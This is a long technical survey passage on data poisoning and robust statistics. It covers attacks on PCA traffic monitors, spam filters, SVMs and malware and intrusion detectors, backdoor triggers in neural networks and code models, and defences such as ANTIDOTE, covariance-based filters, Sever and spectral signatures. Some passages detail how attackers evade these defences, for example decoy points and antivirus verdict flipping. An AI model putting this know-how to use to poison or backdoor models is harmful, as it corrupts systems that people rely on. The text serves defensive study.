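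The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. The first direction is the unit vector v that maximizes the variance of v·y over the measurements y. The monitor treated variation along the leading directions as normal and raised an alarm when the residual, the part of a new measurement outside those directions, was too large. A denial-of-service attack floods one route through the network, which normally leaves a large residual.

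Variance is an average of squares, so it has the same weakness as the mean and the standard deviation. An attacker who plans to flood a route can send junk traffic along it during the training week. If that adds enough variance, PCA treats the route's direction as normal, and the later flood leaves little residual. The attacker can add traffic but not delete any, and must stay within the links' capacity. This limits the volume of junk rather than the number of corrupted measurements, so η doesn't describe this attacker well.

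The monitor missed about 4% of floods on clean data and 28% with junk that raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%. The attacker only needed to observe traffic at the point where the junk entered. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested attackers who began with a little junk and added more each week. When the amount grew by 5% or 15% a week, the miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks. The monitor discarded everything it flagged before retraining, but it checked each week's junk using a model that the previous week's junk had already shifted.

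Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, responded by replacing the two parts of the monitor that relied on non-robust statistics. The first was the variance. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation,

median of |v·y − m|, where m is the median of v·y.

For normally distributed data, Hampel's design problem gives this estimate of spread in the limit of lowest sensitivity. A few very large measurements can no longer pull a direction towards them.

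The second part of ANTIDOTE was a new alarm threshold. The standard formula assumes that residuals are approximately normally distributed. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, again using the median and the median absolute deviation. Nelson found that this change was necessary even without an attacker, because the old formula was tuned to the old directions and would have flagged far too much ordinary traffic with the robust ones.

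On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE did about as well as ordinary PCA. With 10% junk, the trade-off between missed floods and false alarms became much worse for PCA and only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE. Nelson's route-by-route comparison showed that ordinary PCA had a blind spot on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, where even a flood left only a small residual. ANTIDOTE removed this blind spot, but both methods remained moderately vulnerable on one route in Washington.

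This is an early example of a security design based on robust statistics, in which the robustness measure determined what the algorithm maximizes. The evidence is still experimental and covers only the ways of adding junk that the group tried. The algorithm also finds the best direction only approximately. That is tolerable with 54 links, but a spam filter's thousands of features would bring back the difficulties of the Tukey median.

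### How far a detector can drift

A simpler detector keeps the average of past traffic and flags anything farther than r from it. Each accepted point moves the average slightly towards itself. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* proves bounds on how far an attacker with full or limited control of the traffic can move the average.

A short calculation shows why the difference matters. Say the attacker supplies a share η of the accepted points and always places them as far out as the detector allows, at distance r in one direction. If the average has already moved by D, honest points pull it back by an amount proportional to D. The pushes and pulls balance when

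ηr = (1 − η)D, or D = rη/(1 − η).

At η = 0.05, the average settles about 0.05r from where it should be, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker controls all the new data, no honest points pull the average back, and it can move any distance. It still moves slowly, because each new point counts for less as the data accumulate. Moving it by 3r takes about 19 times as much data as the detector started with. The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points, so a careful owner would also watch for a rise in false alarms.

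Such a bound can help check a detector and choose settings such as how quickly it forgets old data. With a similar aim, the thesis *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against three common anomaly detectors and compares the estimates with the numbers needed on standard test data. In the same line of work as ANTIDOTE, *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids* examines how the loss function and the method for learning the threshold affect a detector for smart electricity meters.

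### Support vector machines

By 2012 the attacks had extended to a mainstream classifier, the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) considered an attacker who inserts crafted examples into the training data to raise the error on new data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) specifies that the attacker does not alter the test data.

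*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, reports that a single inserted example raised the error on images of handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%, but that the attacker needs full knowledge of the algorithm and its training data. Few real attackers have that knowledge, so the figure is more useful as a measure of the algorithm's sensitivity than as a forecast of the damage from real attacks.

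The practical argument in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* still holds. An attacker usually can't edit an existing training set but can often supply new data. Malware researchers, for example, gather samples from public websites and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to be attacked, and anyone who writes malware can leave it in those places.

### Malware and intrusion detection in 2026

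Training data now reaches malware detectors by a longer and more open route. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a service that runs it through more than 70 antivirus engines, and subscribers can collect the files and verdicts to train their own detectors. The attacker does not control the labels, but *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this gives only weak protection. Small changes to a file can reverse the engines' verdict while barely changing how the file looks to a detector that learns from its overall features. The attacker needs to know nothing about the detector that will later train on the file.

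Yang and colleagues worked with 241,070 Windows programs, 13 antivirus engines and eight kinds of detector. They picked 30 malicious programs to pass off as harmless and 30 harmless ones to have blocked. Each target had 100 poisoned files, which made up 0.06% of the training data, and the files for all 60 targets made up 3.7%. After training, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets on average, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. With five poisoned files per target, they still misclassified 56% on average.

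These results also assume that the victim collects the poisoned files. A trial on VirusTotal provided mixed support for this assumption. Altered harmless programs went from no detections to about 26 on average, well above the ten or so at which dataset builders commonly label a file malicious. Altered malware fell from 52 detections to 29, still enough for it to be labelled correctly. Getting a competitor's software blocked therefore looks practical today, but getting malware approved by the full set of engines remains unproven.

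If an attacker gets false labels into the data, even a small share can do a lot of damage. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) disguised malware from public repositories to look harmless. When mislabelled examples made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of disguised malware that got past the retrained classifier rose from 26% to 93%. In network intrusion detection, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors with 0.001% of the training data, or ten records in a million. The detectors still worked almost normally on clean traffic.

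It is hard to argue that an attacker could not reach shares this small. The attack that ruined SpamBayes used a larger share, 1%, but it had to damage the whole filter, while a backdoor or an attack on a single target has to change only a small part of a model's behavior.

Yang and colleagues tried six existing defences, and the attack still succeeded 82% of the time under the strongest. Spelter and colleagues propose checking the finished model by training a second model to imitate it, looking for differences in behaviour between the two, and searching for input features that a trigger might use. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) retrains four types of model on poisoned traffic from internet-connected devices and compares how much each degrades. Industrial control systems have had less attention. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for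 Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that research in that area has covered evasion far more than corrupted training data, and that the existing poisoning studies mostly concern detectors that update while running.

RONI's designers had already anticipated a further difficulty for malware detectors, which most need the newest and most unusual samples because malware changes quickly. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies a set-up in which the owner runs a second program that picks out the samples least like the old training data and adds them to the new training set. The attacker supplies samples through the same third-party intelligence platforms as everyone else. If those samples look unusual enough, they can make up a larger share of the new training data than of the incoming files. Rejecting unusual samples would prevent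 this, but it would also stop the detector from learning about new malware.

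## Efficient estimation in many dimensions: a certificate inside the algorithm, from 2016

ANTIDOTE had no proof, and the accurate methods that did have one were too slow for data with thousands of features. In April 2016, two groups independently published the first methods that were both fast and accurate in many dimensions. Like the Tukey median, these methods estimate the centre of a contaminated set of points, each with d coordinates.

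*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension d. The error of earlier efficient methods grew roughly as √d, and *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) reduced that factor to √log d. Both papers built on the same observation about variance, which gives a certificate that an algorithm can compute as it runs.

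### Hostile points that look ordinary

Suppose the clean points are normal with variance 1 in every direction, and the dimension d is 10,000. A typical clean point then lies about √d = 100 from the centre, because its squared deviations across the 10,000 dimensions add up to about 10,000. A defender can safely delete points at distance 300, but an attacker can put the hostile 1% at distance 100, all in the same direction. Those points are no farther out than typical clean points, and they shift the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1.

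The attacker could instead scatter the hostile points at distance 100 in random directions. They might then be impossible to tell from honest ones, but their effects on the mean would mostly cancel. So, as Diakonikolas and Kane point out, an algorithm only has to detect when many hostile points shift the mean in the same direction, and doesn't have to find every one.

### The covariance certificate

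Hostile points that push the same way increase the variance. Suppose a share η of the points moves the mean by δ along some direction. Those points must lie δ/η from the true centre on average, measured along that direction. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so they contribute at least

η × (δ/η)² = δ²/η

to the variance there. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the hostile points lie 50 units out on average and add a variance of 25 to data whose clean variance is 1. If the shift runs along the diagonal, it amounts to only 0.005 in each of the 10,000 coordinates, which is easy to overlook. A variance of 26 along the diagonal is not.

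The remaining problem is checking every direction, which makes the Tukey median slow to compute. Checking them is much easier for variance than for a median, because variance is a quadratic function of the direction. The largest variance over all directions is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and standard routines find this eigenvalue and its direction in polynomial time.

The certificate comes from running the argument backwards. Call the largest eigenvalue 1 + λ, and let D be the distance between the mean of the remaining honest points and the mean of the hostile ones. Along the line through the two means, the variance of the whole sample is

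(1 − η) × (honest variance) + η × (hostile variance) + η(1 − η)D².

This total is at most 1 + λ, and the hostile variance cannot be negative. If the honest variance is close to 1, then D can be at most about √(λ/η). The hostile points move the overall mean by ηD, which is therefore at most about √(ηλ). The full bound in Diakonikolas and Kane is

error ≤ C(β + √(ηλ)),

where C is a constant and β is a floor set by the clean data. At η = 0.01, ignoring C and β, an excess eigenvalue of 25 allows an error of 0.5, while an excess of 0.1 allows only 0.03.

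This bound applies to the particular data set the defender holds, unlike a breakdown point. It still assumes that the attacker's share is at most η and that the clean data is well behaved, and nobody can confirm either assumption from contaminated data.

### Stability: what the clean data must satisfy

Under nasty noise the attacker also deletes honest points, which biases the ones that remain. Deleting the top 1% of a bell curve with variance 1 lowers its mean by 0.027. Deleting 0.5% at each end instead lowers its variance to 0.92, so the eigenvalue test would miss some variance added by the attacker's points.

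The stability condition limits both effects. A clean sample is stable with floor β if every subset that contains at least a share 1 − η of it satisfies the following in every direction:

- the subset's mean is within β of the true centre;
- its variance around the true centre is within β²/η of 1.

According to Diakonikolas and Kane, every known robust algorithm for estimating means uses this condition or a variant of it. Jacob Steinhardt, Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant studied a version of the first requirement alone, which they called resilience. Resilience is enough to estimate the mean if computing time does not matter. Any two subsets that each contain nearly all the data overlap heavily, so if both are resilient, their means are both close to the mean of the overlap, and so to each other. The requirement on variance lets an algorithm replace the search over subsets with an eigenvalue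 computation.

The smallest achievable β depends on how often the clean data takes extreme values. For normal data, β is about η√log(1/η), or 0.02 at η = 0.01. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, β rises to about √η, or 0.1. No algorithm can do better under that weaker assumption, as an example from Bahng and Zhang shows. In one case, all the clean data equals 0. In another, 99% equals 0 and 1% equals 10, which gives a mean of 0.1 and a variance just under 1. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can make either case look like the other.

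The amount of data needed grows with the dimension d, and only the error that the attacker adds is independent of it. Normal data requires on the order of d/η² points for stability, which is 10^8 for d = 10,000 and η = 0.01. The weaker assumption requires about d/η, or a million. A company with 10,000 messages and 10,000 features has far too little data, and even without an attacker its sampling error would be about √(d/n) = 1.

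### The filter

The filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced uses the certificate as a test inside the algorithm. In the general form that Diakonikolas and Kane give, it works as follows:

1. Delete points that are absurdly far from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the mean, the covariance matrix, its largest eigenvalue and the corresponding direction v.
3. If the eigenvalue is close to its clean value, return the mean and stop.
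4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along v. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring share η, and set all the others to zero.
5. Remove points at random, each with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. Go back to step 2.

In the earlier example, 1% of the points lie 50 units out and the sample mean is off by 0.5. A hostile point scores about 2,450, and an honest one scores 1.25 on average. In every 10,000 points, the 100 hostile ones score 245,000 in total and the 9,900 honest ones about 12,400. Even if step 4 kept every score, step 5 would remove all 100 hostile points and only about five honest ones.

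A careful attacker will raise the variance much less than this, which is when step 4 matters. With or without an attack, the honest points have a combined score of about 10,000 per 10,000 points, which could far exceed the scores of a few hostile ones. But the most extreme 1% of a normal sample contributes only about 0.08 of its variance of 1. If the variance along v is 1.6, most of the extra 0.6 has to come from hostile points. Among the points that step 4 leaves eligible for removal, the hostile ones therefore have at least as high a combined score as the honest ones, so each round removes at least as many hostile points as honest ones on average.

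The attacker controls only ηn points, which also limits how many honest points the filter removes. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least 2/3, the filter never removes more than a small multiple of ηn honest points. Each round removes at least the highest-scoring point, so the filter must eventually stop, and it then returns a certified mean.

In step 5, the algorithm can draw one random threshold and remove everything above it, decide on each point separately, or reduce the points' weights without removing any. These variants have similar guarantees. Diakonikolas and Kane report experiments in which the single threshold had an advantage on real data, usually finishing in a few rounds, whereas reweighting can take as many rounds as there are hostile points.

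Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a second algorithm, which searches for weights on the points that make the weighted covariance close to its clean value. The set of good weights depends on the unknown centre, so the algorithm has no explicit description of it. But when candidate weights fail the eigenvalue test, the algorithm uses the direction in which they failed to adjust them. This method requires only stability, but it relies on the ellipsoid method, a general optimization procedure that runs in polynomial time but is quite slow.

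### Decoys, and a method that halves the dimension

The direction of greatest variance need not be the direction in which the mean has shifted. Lai and colleagues describe an attack that places a tenth of the hostile points far from the centre, on both sides along one line. These decoys cancel out, so they do not move the mean, but they make that line the direction of greatest variance. The other hostile points shift the mean in a perpendicular direction. A filter can handle this by removing the decoys and testing again.

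Lai and colleagues use half of the remaining directions at a time instead of relying on any single one. Their algorithm first trims distant points, which keeps the total variance over all d directions close to d. Honest data contributes a variance of about 1 in each direction, so the variance must be close to 1 throughout the half of the directions where it is lowest. The certificate applies in those directions, and the ordinary mean is accurate there. The algorithm keeps that part of the estimate, projects the data onto the other half of the directions, and repeats. Going from 10,000 dimensions to one takes 14 halvings, and the algorithm uses the median in the last dimension. Their program took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

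| Method | Order of the error | At d = 10,000 and η = 0.01, constants aside |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, or the mean after trimming distant points | η√d | 1 |
| Lai and colleagues, normal data | η√log d | 0.03 |
| Filter, normal data | η√log(1/η) | 0.02 |
| Filter, variance at most 1 and nothing else known | √η | 0.1 |
| Best possible with unlimited computing time, normal data | η | 0.01 |

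At this size, the two 2016 methods perform similarly, and both are much better than the older ones. For a real system, the fourth row matters more than the third, because the 0.02 requires the defender to know the clean variance in every direction, which nobody knows for the words in a company's mail.

One answer is to estimate the covariance robustly first. The covariance of centred data is the mean of the products of pairs of coordinates, so a filter can estimate it as a mean with about d² entries. The filter requires a bound on how much those products vary, which for normal data depends on the covariance being estimated. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an iterative method that starts with twice the sample covariance as an upper bound. This bound is safe because an attacker can inflate variance a great deal but cannot reduce it by much. Filtering with it gives a better estimate, which serves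 as the next bound, and the process repeats until the error is about η log(1/η). This again requires a lot of data, on the order of d²/η² points, or 10^12 in the running example.

### Faster versions and the limits of speed

Each round of the filter computes little more than one top eigenvector, so the filter runs much faster than the ellipsoid method. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) adapted the 2016 estimators to real data. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) lists convex programs, filters and gradient-style methods that all succeed under stability, and proves that any such method also reaches nearly the best possible accuracy on heavy-tailed data. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) restates the stability condition for distributions instead of stored samples, and scores points along several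 directions at once. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) continues work on the weighted version by studying reweighting with mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent.

None of these closes the gap between the third and last rows of the table. Under Huber contamination, efficient algorithms reach an error of order η. Under nasty noise, Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that any statistical-query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through estimates of averages, needs more than polynomial time to beat η√log(1/η). This is strong evidence of a barrier but not a proof for every algorithm. The barrier matters little in practice, because the factor √log(1/η) is 2.1 at η = 0.01 and only 3.7 at one in a million.

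The gap is wider when the defender knows that at most k coordinates of the centre differ from zero, but not which ones. With unlimited time, about k log(d/k)/η² points are enough, because the algorithm only has to check the variance in directions that involve k coordinates. Finding the worst such direction is a hard problem, so although the certificate exists, no known fast algorithm can compute it. Efficient methods check a looser condition and need roughly k times as much data, and statistical-query evidence suggests that this increase is also unavoidable.

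Variance is also a crude measure when the covariance is unknown, and higher moments, such as the average fourth power of the distance from the mean along a direction, can improve on it. Unlike the largest variance, the largest fourth moment over all directions is hard to compute in general. An algorithm can instead look for a sum-of-squares proof, which bounds a polynomial by writing the difference between the bound and the polynomial as a sum of squares. A program can both find and check such a proof. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) applies this approach to log-concave data, a broad family that includes the normal and exponential distributions. Under nasty noise with unknown covariance, the error in the mean is of order η log(1/η), about 0.05 at η = 0.01, measured relative to the natural spread in each direction. The method needs quasi-polynomial time and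 data, which is more than any polynomial but much less than exponential.

Restricting the attacker can remove the error floor. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026), every hostile point comes from a copy of the clean distribution that the attacker has shifted. For normal and Laplace data, the error then shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This is a reasonable model of sensors with an unknown offset, but someone deliberately poisoning the data has no reason to limit themselves to such shifts.

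### When most of the data is hostile

An attacker who controls half the data or more can create a fake cloud of points as convincing as the real one. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what a learner can still do when only a fraction α of the data is genuine, where α may be far below one half. Their learner returns a short list of estimates, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning, after list decoding, a similar idea in the theory of error-correcting codes.

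If α = 0.1, the attacker can build nine fake clouds, so the list needs about ten entries. Hostile data that differs from the honest data enough to do much harm forms a separate cluster with its own place on the list. Charikar and colleagues prove an error bound of σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, where σ² bounds the clean variance in any direction. For α = 0.1, σ/√α is about 3.2σ. This is large compared with the filter's error at 1% contamination, but much smaller than the distance from a typical honest point to the centre, which may be 100σ in 10,000 dimensions.

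A small amount of trusted data is then enough to identify the right entry. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and the number of verified points it requires grows only as the logarithm of the length of the list. Bahng and Zhang note that a single clean point can be enough, even though that point alone would be a very poor estimate of the centre. This suggests that a handful of carefully checked messages could help a spam filter more than their number implies. However, the method requires a lot of computation because it solves a large semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sever* that it also loses a good deal of accuracy when there are no outliers.

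### Sever: filtering the gradients

Sever extends the filter from estimating means to ordinary training. ERM normally stops at parameters where the average gradient of the loss is zero. The gradient of one example measures the strength and direction of that example's pull on the parameters, much as the score ψ does in Huber's estimator. Corrupted examples can change the trained model only by changing the average gradient. The covariance certificate applies to this average because it is a mean.

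The algorithm wraps around any standard training routine:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared gradient along it.
4. If the variance is too large, remove high-scoring examples as in the filter and train again. Otherwise, return the model.

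On each pass, either the filter removes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones on average, or the variance is small enough to certify that the average gradient on clean data is also near zero. In the second case, the model is close to a stationary point of the clean loss, with a remaining gradient of order σ√η, where σ² now bounds the variance of the clean gradients. For a convex loss, such as a support vector machine's, this means the model is close to the best one. For a neural network, the guarantee is much weaker, because a stationary point may still be a poor model.

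Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a support vector machine that classified spam, trained on 4,137 Enron messages with 5,116 features. The error was 3% without an attack. They then added 1% of hostile messages, using 96 settings of a strong published attack, and the highest error with Sever was 7.34%. Simpler defences, which removed examples with a large loss, a large gradient or a large distance from the mean, had errors between 13.4% and 20.5% under attacks that defeated them. These defences fail because coordinated hostile examples often have a lower loss than clean ones once the model has trained on them.

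At 3% contamination, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The model had classified some of the hostile messages correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. After two rounds of removal had eliminated the others, the model began to misclassify these messages, and their scores rose sharply. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks that had caused trouble.

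The other test used ridge regression to predict the activity of drug candidates from 410 features. With 10% of the examples supplied by an attacker, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on the original data. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they removed mainly good examples, which increased the attacker's share of the data.

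These are good results, but they do not test the guarantee. In the experiments, Sever removed a preset share of examples for a preset number of rounds, without the stopping test, so the defender had to know η. For support vector machines, the theory requires on the order of d/η examples, or about 500,000 for the spam experiment, which had less than a hundredth of that. Even with enough data, the theory allows an excess loss of order η^(1/4), which is 0.32 at 1% contamination. The spam experiment does support scoring examples along the direction of greatest gradient variance, which finds hostile examples much better than scoring them by the size of their individual losses or gradients. Sever also needs the clean gradients to have no directions of large natural variance, and Diakonikolas and colleagues concede that real data often has a few.

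Researchers have also used the same idea to learn classifiers, with higher-degree polynomials in place of variance, and to average the updates that many devices send to a shared model.

### Looking for backdoors in a network's representations

A backdoor hardly changes the error on clean data, so a defence that protects the average clean loss has little evidence for detecting one. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tried robust-training filters of the kind just described and found that they did not reliably detect backdoored examples. They had more success applying the variance test to a network's learned representation, the list of numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image.

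In the attacks they studied, the attacker adds, for example, images of cars that carry a small mark as the trigger and the label "cat". The network learns that the mark means "cat", so its later layers amplify the mark. The representations of the poisoned images then form a separate group within the cat class. To find these images, the defender first trains a network. For each class, the defender then finds the direction in which the images' representations vary most and removes the images with the highest squared distance along it. The share removed is 1.5 times the assumed contamination rate. Finally, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

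A lemma states when this works. Suppose the clean and poisoned representations each have variance at most σ² in every direction, and the poisoned ones make up a share η of the class. The top direction separates them almost completely if the distance D between their means satisfies

D² ≥ 6σ²/η.

This is the covariance certificate again, because a group at distance D adds a variance of about ηD², which must be large relative to σ² to be detected. The groups must be 11σ apart at η = 5% and 35σ apart at η = 0.5%, so an attack that needs fewer images is harder to detect.

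Tran and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of one class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 5,000 training examples per class. The networks then put between 74% and nearly 100% of triggered test images in the attacker's class, while clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. After one round of removal and retraining, the rate fell to 8.3% in the worst case, compared with 8.0% for a network that had never seen poisoned data. In one experiment, poisoned car images raised the cat class's largest singular value, which measures spread along the direction of greatest variation, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same test failed on raw pixels because ordinary images vary too much.

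The lemma points to two ways the method can fail. One is that the clean representations already vary a lot in some direction. Suppose their variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisoned images add 25 to the second. The defender will look along the first direction and remove clean images. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) address this by estimating the clean mean and covariance with robust methods that descend from the 2016 work, then rescaling the data so that the clean variance is about 1 in every direction. In the example, the two variances become 1 and 26, so the defender looks along the poisoned direction instead. Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor whenever one of the benchmark attacks had succeeded, including in cases that were hopeless for earlier methods. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual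 Federated Learning* later justified the approach theoretically in a simplified setting.

Results on newer attacks have been less consistent. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on backdoors in small synthetic training sets that stand in for large ones. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples well on images of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on STL10 never exceeded 50%. These were the results even though the defender knew which class the attacker had targeted.

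The spectral method can also fail because the poisoned and clean representations are not far apart to begin with, in which case no rescaling helps. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) studied poisoned images that resemble the target class and carry no visible trigger during training. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the spectral method flagged 135 as suspicious. For most pairs of classes it caught none of the 100, and in its best case about half. Mislabelled images with a visible mark, the kind that Tran and colleagues studied, are much easier to detect because they force the network to separate their representations from those of clean images.

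Spectral signatures are still used for newer kinds of model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code, where the backdoors it tested worked every time even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The theory, however, does not cover how the network learns its representation, and the defence depends on that step. Stability is an assumption about clean data, and an attacker cannot change how honest mail or measurements are distributed. But a network learns its representation from the contaminated data, so the attacker can influence the geometry that the test relies on. Bahng and Zhang list defences against attacks that distort the representation as an open problem.

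## Classification with corrupted examples: the error limit and how it was reached, 1985 to 2026

Classification tasks such as spam filtering require a rule that assigns labels, rather than an estimate of a mean like the one the 2016 filters produce. Theorists have studied how to learn such rules from corrupted examples since Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. They wanted to know the lowest error a learner can achieve on clean data, however many examples it collects, when an attacker controls a share η of them. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed in 1993 that the limit is η/(1 − η) for malicious noise, and Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that it is 2η for nasty noise. Both limits apply to learners that must choose one label for each message. In April 2026, Blanc proved that a learner can cut these errors by a quarter to a half if it may answer with probabilities.

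### Why fixed labels cannot beat 2η

Suppose a company's 10,000 training messages include 1,000 copies of one newsletter, and the attacker controls 500 messages, so η = 0.05. Under nasty noise, the attacker can flip the labels on half of the copies. The learner then sees 500 copies labelled "spam" and 500 labelled "legitimate", whether or not the newsletter is spam. Whichever label the learner chooses is wrong in one of these two cases, and in that case it misclassifies 10% of the company's mail, however large the sample.

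The general proof needs only two candidate rules that differ on a single input, which appears with probability 2η. A malicious attacker cannot choose which messages to alter, so it balances the labels by inserting copies with the wrong label. If the newsletter has probability p, honest copies make up (1 − η)p of the sample and the inserted copies make up η. The two shares are equal when p = η/(1 − η), which is 5.3% when η is 5%.

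ERM does no worse than this. The true rule disagrees with at most 500 labels in the corrupted sample, so the rule ERM picks also disagrees with at most 500. In the worst case, all of those mistakes fall on honest messages. The attacker may also have replaced 500 honest messages, which the learner never saw and might get wrong too. That makes 1,000 mistakes on the original 10,000 messages, a rate of 2η, to which the excess error ε is added. Under malicious noise, the 9,500 or so surviving honest messages are still a fair sample of the company's mail, so at most 500 mistakes among them give an error of at most η/(1 − η).

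### Answering with a probability

A randomized classifier assigns each message a probability and labels it spam with that probability. Its error is the average probability that it assigns the wrong label. If it labels the newsletter spam with probability one half, it mislabels half of the copies on average, whether or not the newsletter is spam, and its error is 5% instead of 10%.

Blanc finds the 2η bound unsatisfactory because the attacker in the proof produces random-looking labels while the learner has to answer with a fixed one. The proof also depends on a message that recurs very often, and a practical system could store the right label for it. When no message is that common, the learner can turn its probabilities into a fixed rule by using them to draw a label at random once for each possible message and keeping that label. The errors average out over many different messages, so the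 fixed rule is about as accurate as the randomized one.

| Attacker | Best error, fixed labels | Best error, probabilities | At η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, any distribution of mail | 2η | 3η/2 | 10% and 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, distribution known to the learner | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |
| Label-only corruption | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

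Part of the first row dates from 1999, when Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no learner can achieve an error below η/(2(1 − η)) under malicious noise. They could approach this limit only with a sample larger than the number of possible messages. With a sample of reasonable size, they reached an error of six sevenths of η/(1 − η), which is 4.5% here, but their method required solving a combinatorial problem that nobody knew how to solve quickly.

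The 3η/2 in the second row was a surprise, since the best earlier bounds were η and 2η and many people would have expected the answer to be one or the other. A version of the newsletter example shows where it comes from. Suppose the clean sample has 500 copies of a newsletter, 500 invoices from one supplier, and 9,000 messages that each occur once. The attacker turns 499 of the invoices into newsletters with the wrong label and flips the label on the last invoice. The sample now has 999 newsletters with almost evenly split labels, so the learner can do no better than guess at random, which misclassifies half the newsletters, or 2.5% of all messages. The remaining invoice is marked "spam" and looks like any other one-off message. Nearly all one-off messages have correct labels, so the learner should accept this label too, and it will then block every invoice the supplier sends, which is another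 5% of messages. The total error is 7.5%, or 3η/2 for η = 5%.

A learner given the distribution of mail would detect that invoices, which should make up 5% of the sample, are almost entirely missing. Access to that distribution accounts for the difference between the second and third rows.

The attacker in this proof can choose a distorted distribution in advance, without seeing the sample, so the extra damage comes from removing honest messages rather than from reacting to the data. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem that adaptive and oblivious attackers are equivalent. For labels, the theorem implies that an attacker who flips chosen labels is equivalent to agnostic noise. Blanc proves the result in the last row of the table directly for the adaptive attacker, which avoids the larger sample needed to convert an oblivious result into an adaptive one.

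### One classifier that is safe for every candidate rule

The learner knows neither which messages are hostile nor which rule is true. Blanc's solution is to require a guarantee relative to every candidate rule c at once. For malicious noise, the requirement is that

(share of messages where c matches the label and the classifier errs) ≤ ½ × (share where c contradicts the label).

A 30% chance of the wrong label counts as 0.3 of a mistake. The true rule contradicts at most 500 labels, so the classifier makes at most 250 mistakes on the 9,500 honest messages, or 2.6%. Under nasty noise, the same classifier may also be wrong about all 500 honest messages that the attacker replaced. The total is at most 750 mistakes in 10,000, which is the 3η/2 in the table.

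To turn this into something an algorithm can minimize, write labels y as 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate, and let h(x) be the classifier's average answer, between −1 and 1. The requirement is then ℓ(c, h) ≤ 0 for every c, where

ℓ(c, h) = average over the sample of [2c(x)y − h(x)c(x) − h(x)y].

Each message contributes to the loss four times the classifier's chance of a mistake if c matches the label, and −2 if c contradicts it. The loss does not include η, so the defender does not have to guess its value.

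To show that some classifier satisfies all these requirements together, Blanc treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a classifier and the other picks a candidate rule. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the order of play makes no difference if both players may randomize. It is therefore enough to find, for each mixture of candidates, a classifier whose average loss over that mixture is at most zero. This is much easier because the classifier can depend on the mixture.

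Let m be the mixture's average vote on a message, from −1 if every rule calls it legitimate to 1 if every rule calls it spam. A classifier that answers g(m) has a loss of at most zero whenever

2m/(1 + m) ≤ g(m) ≤ 2m/(1 − m).

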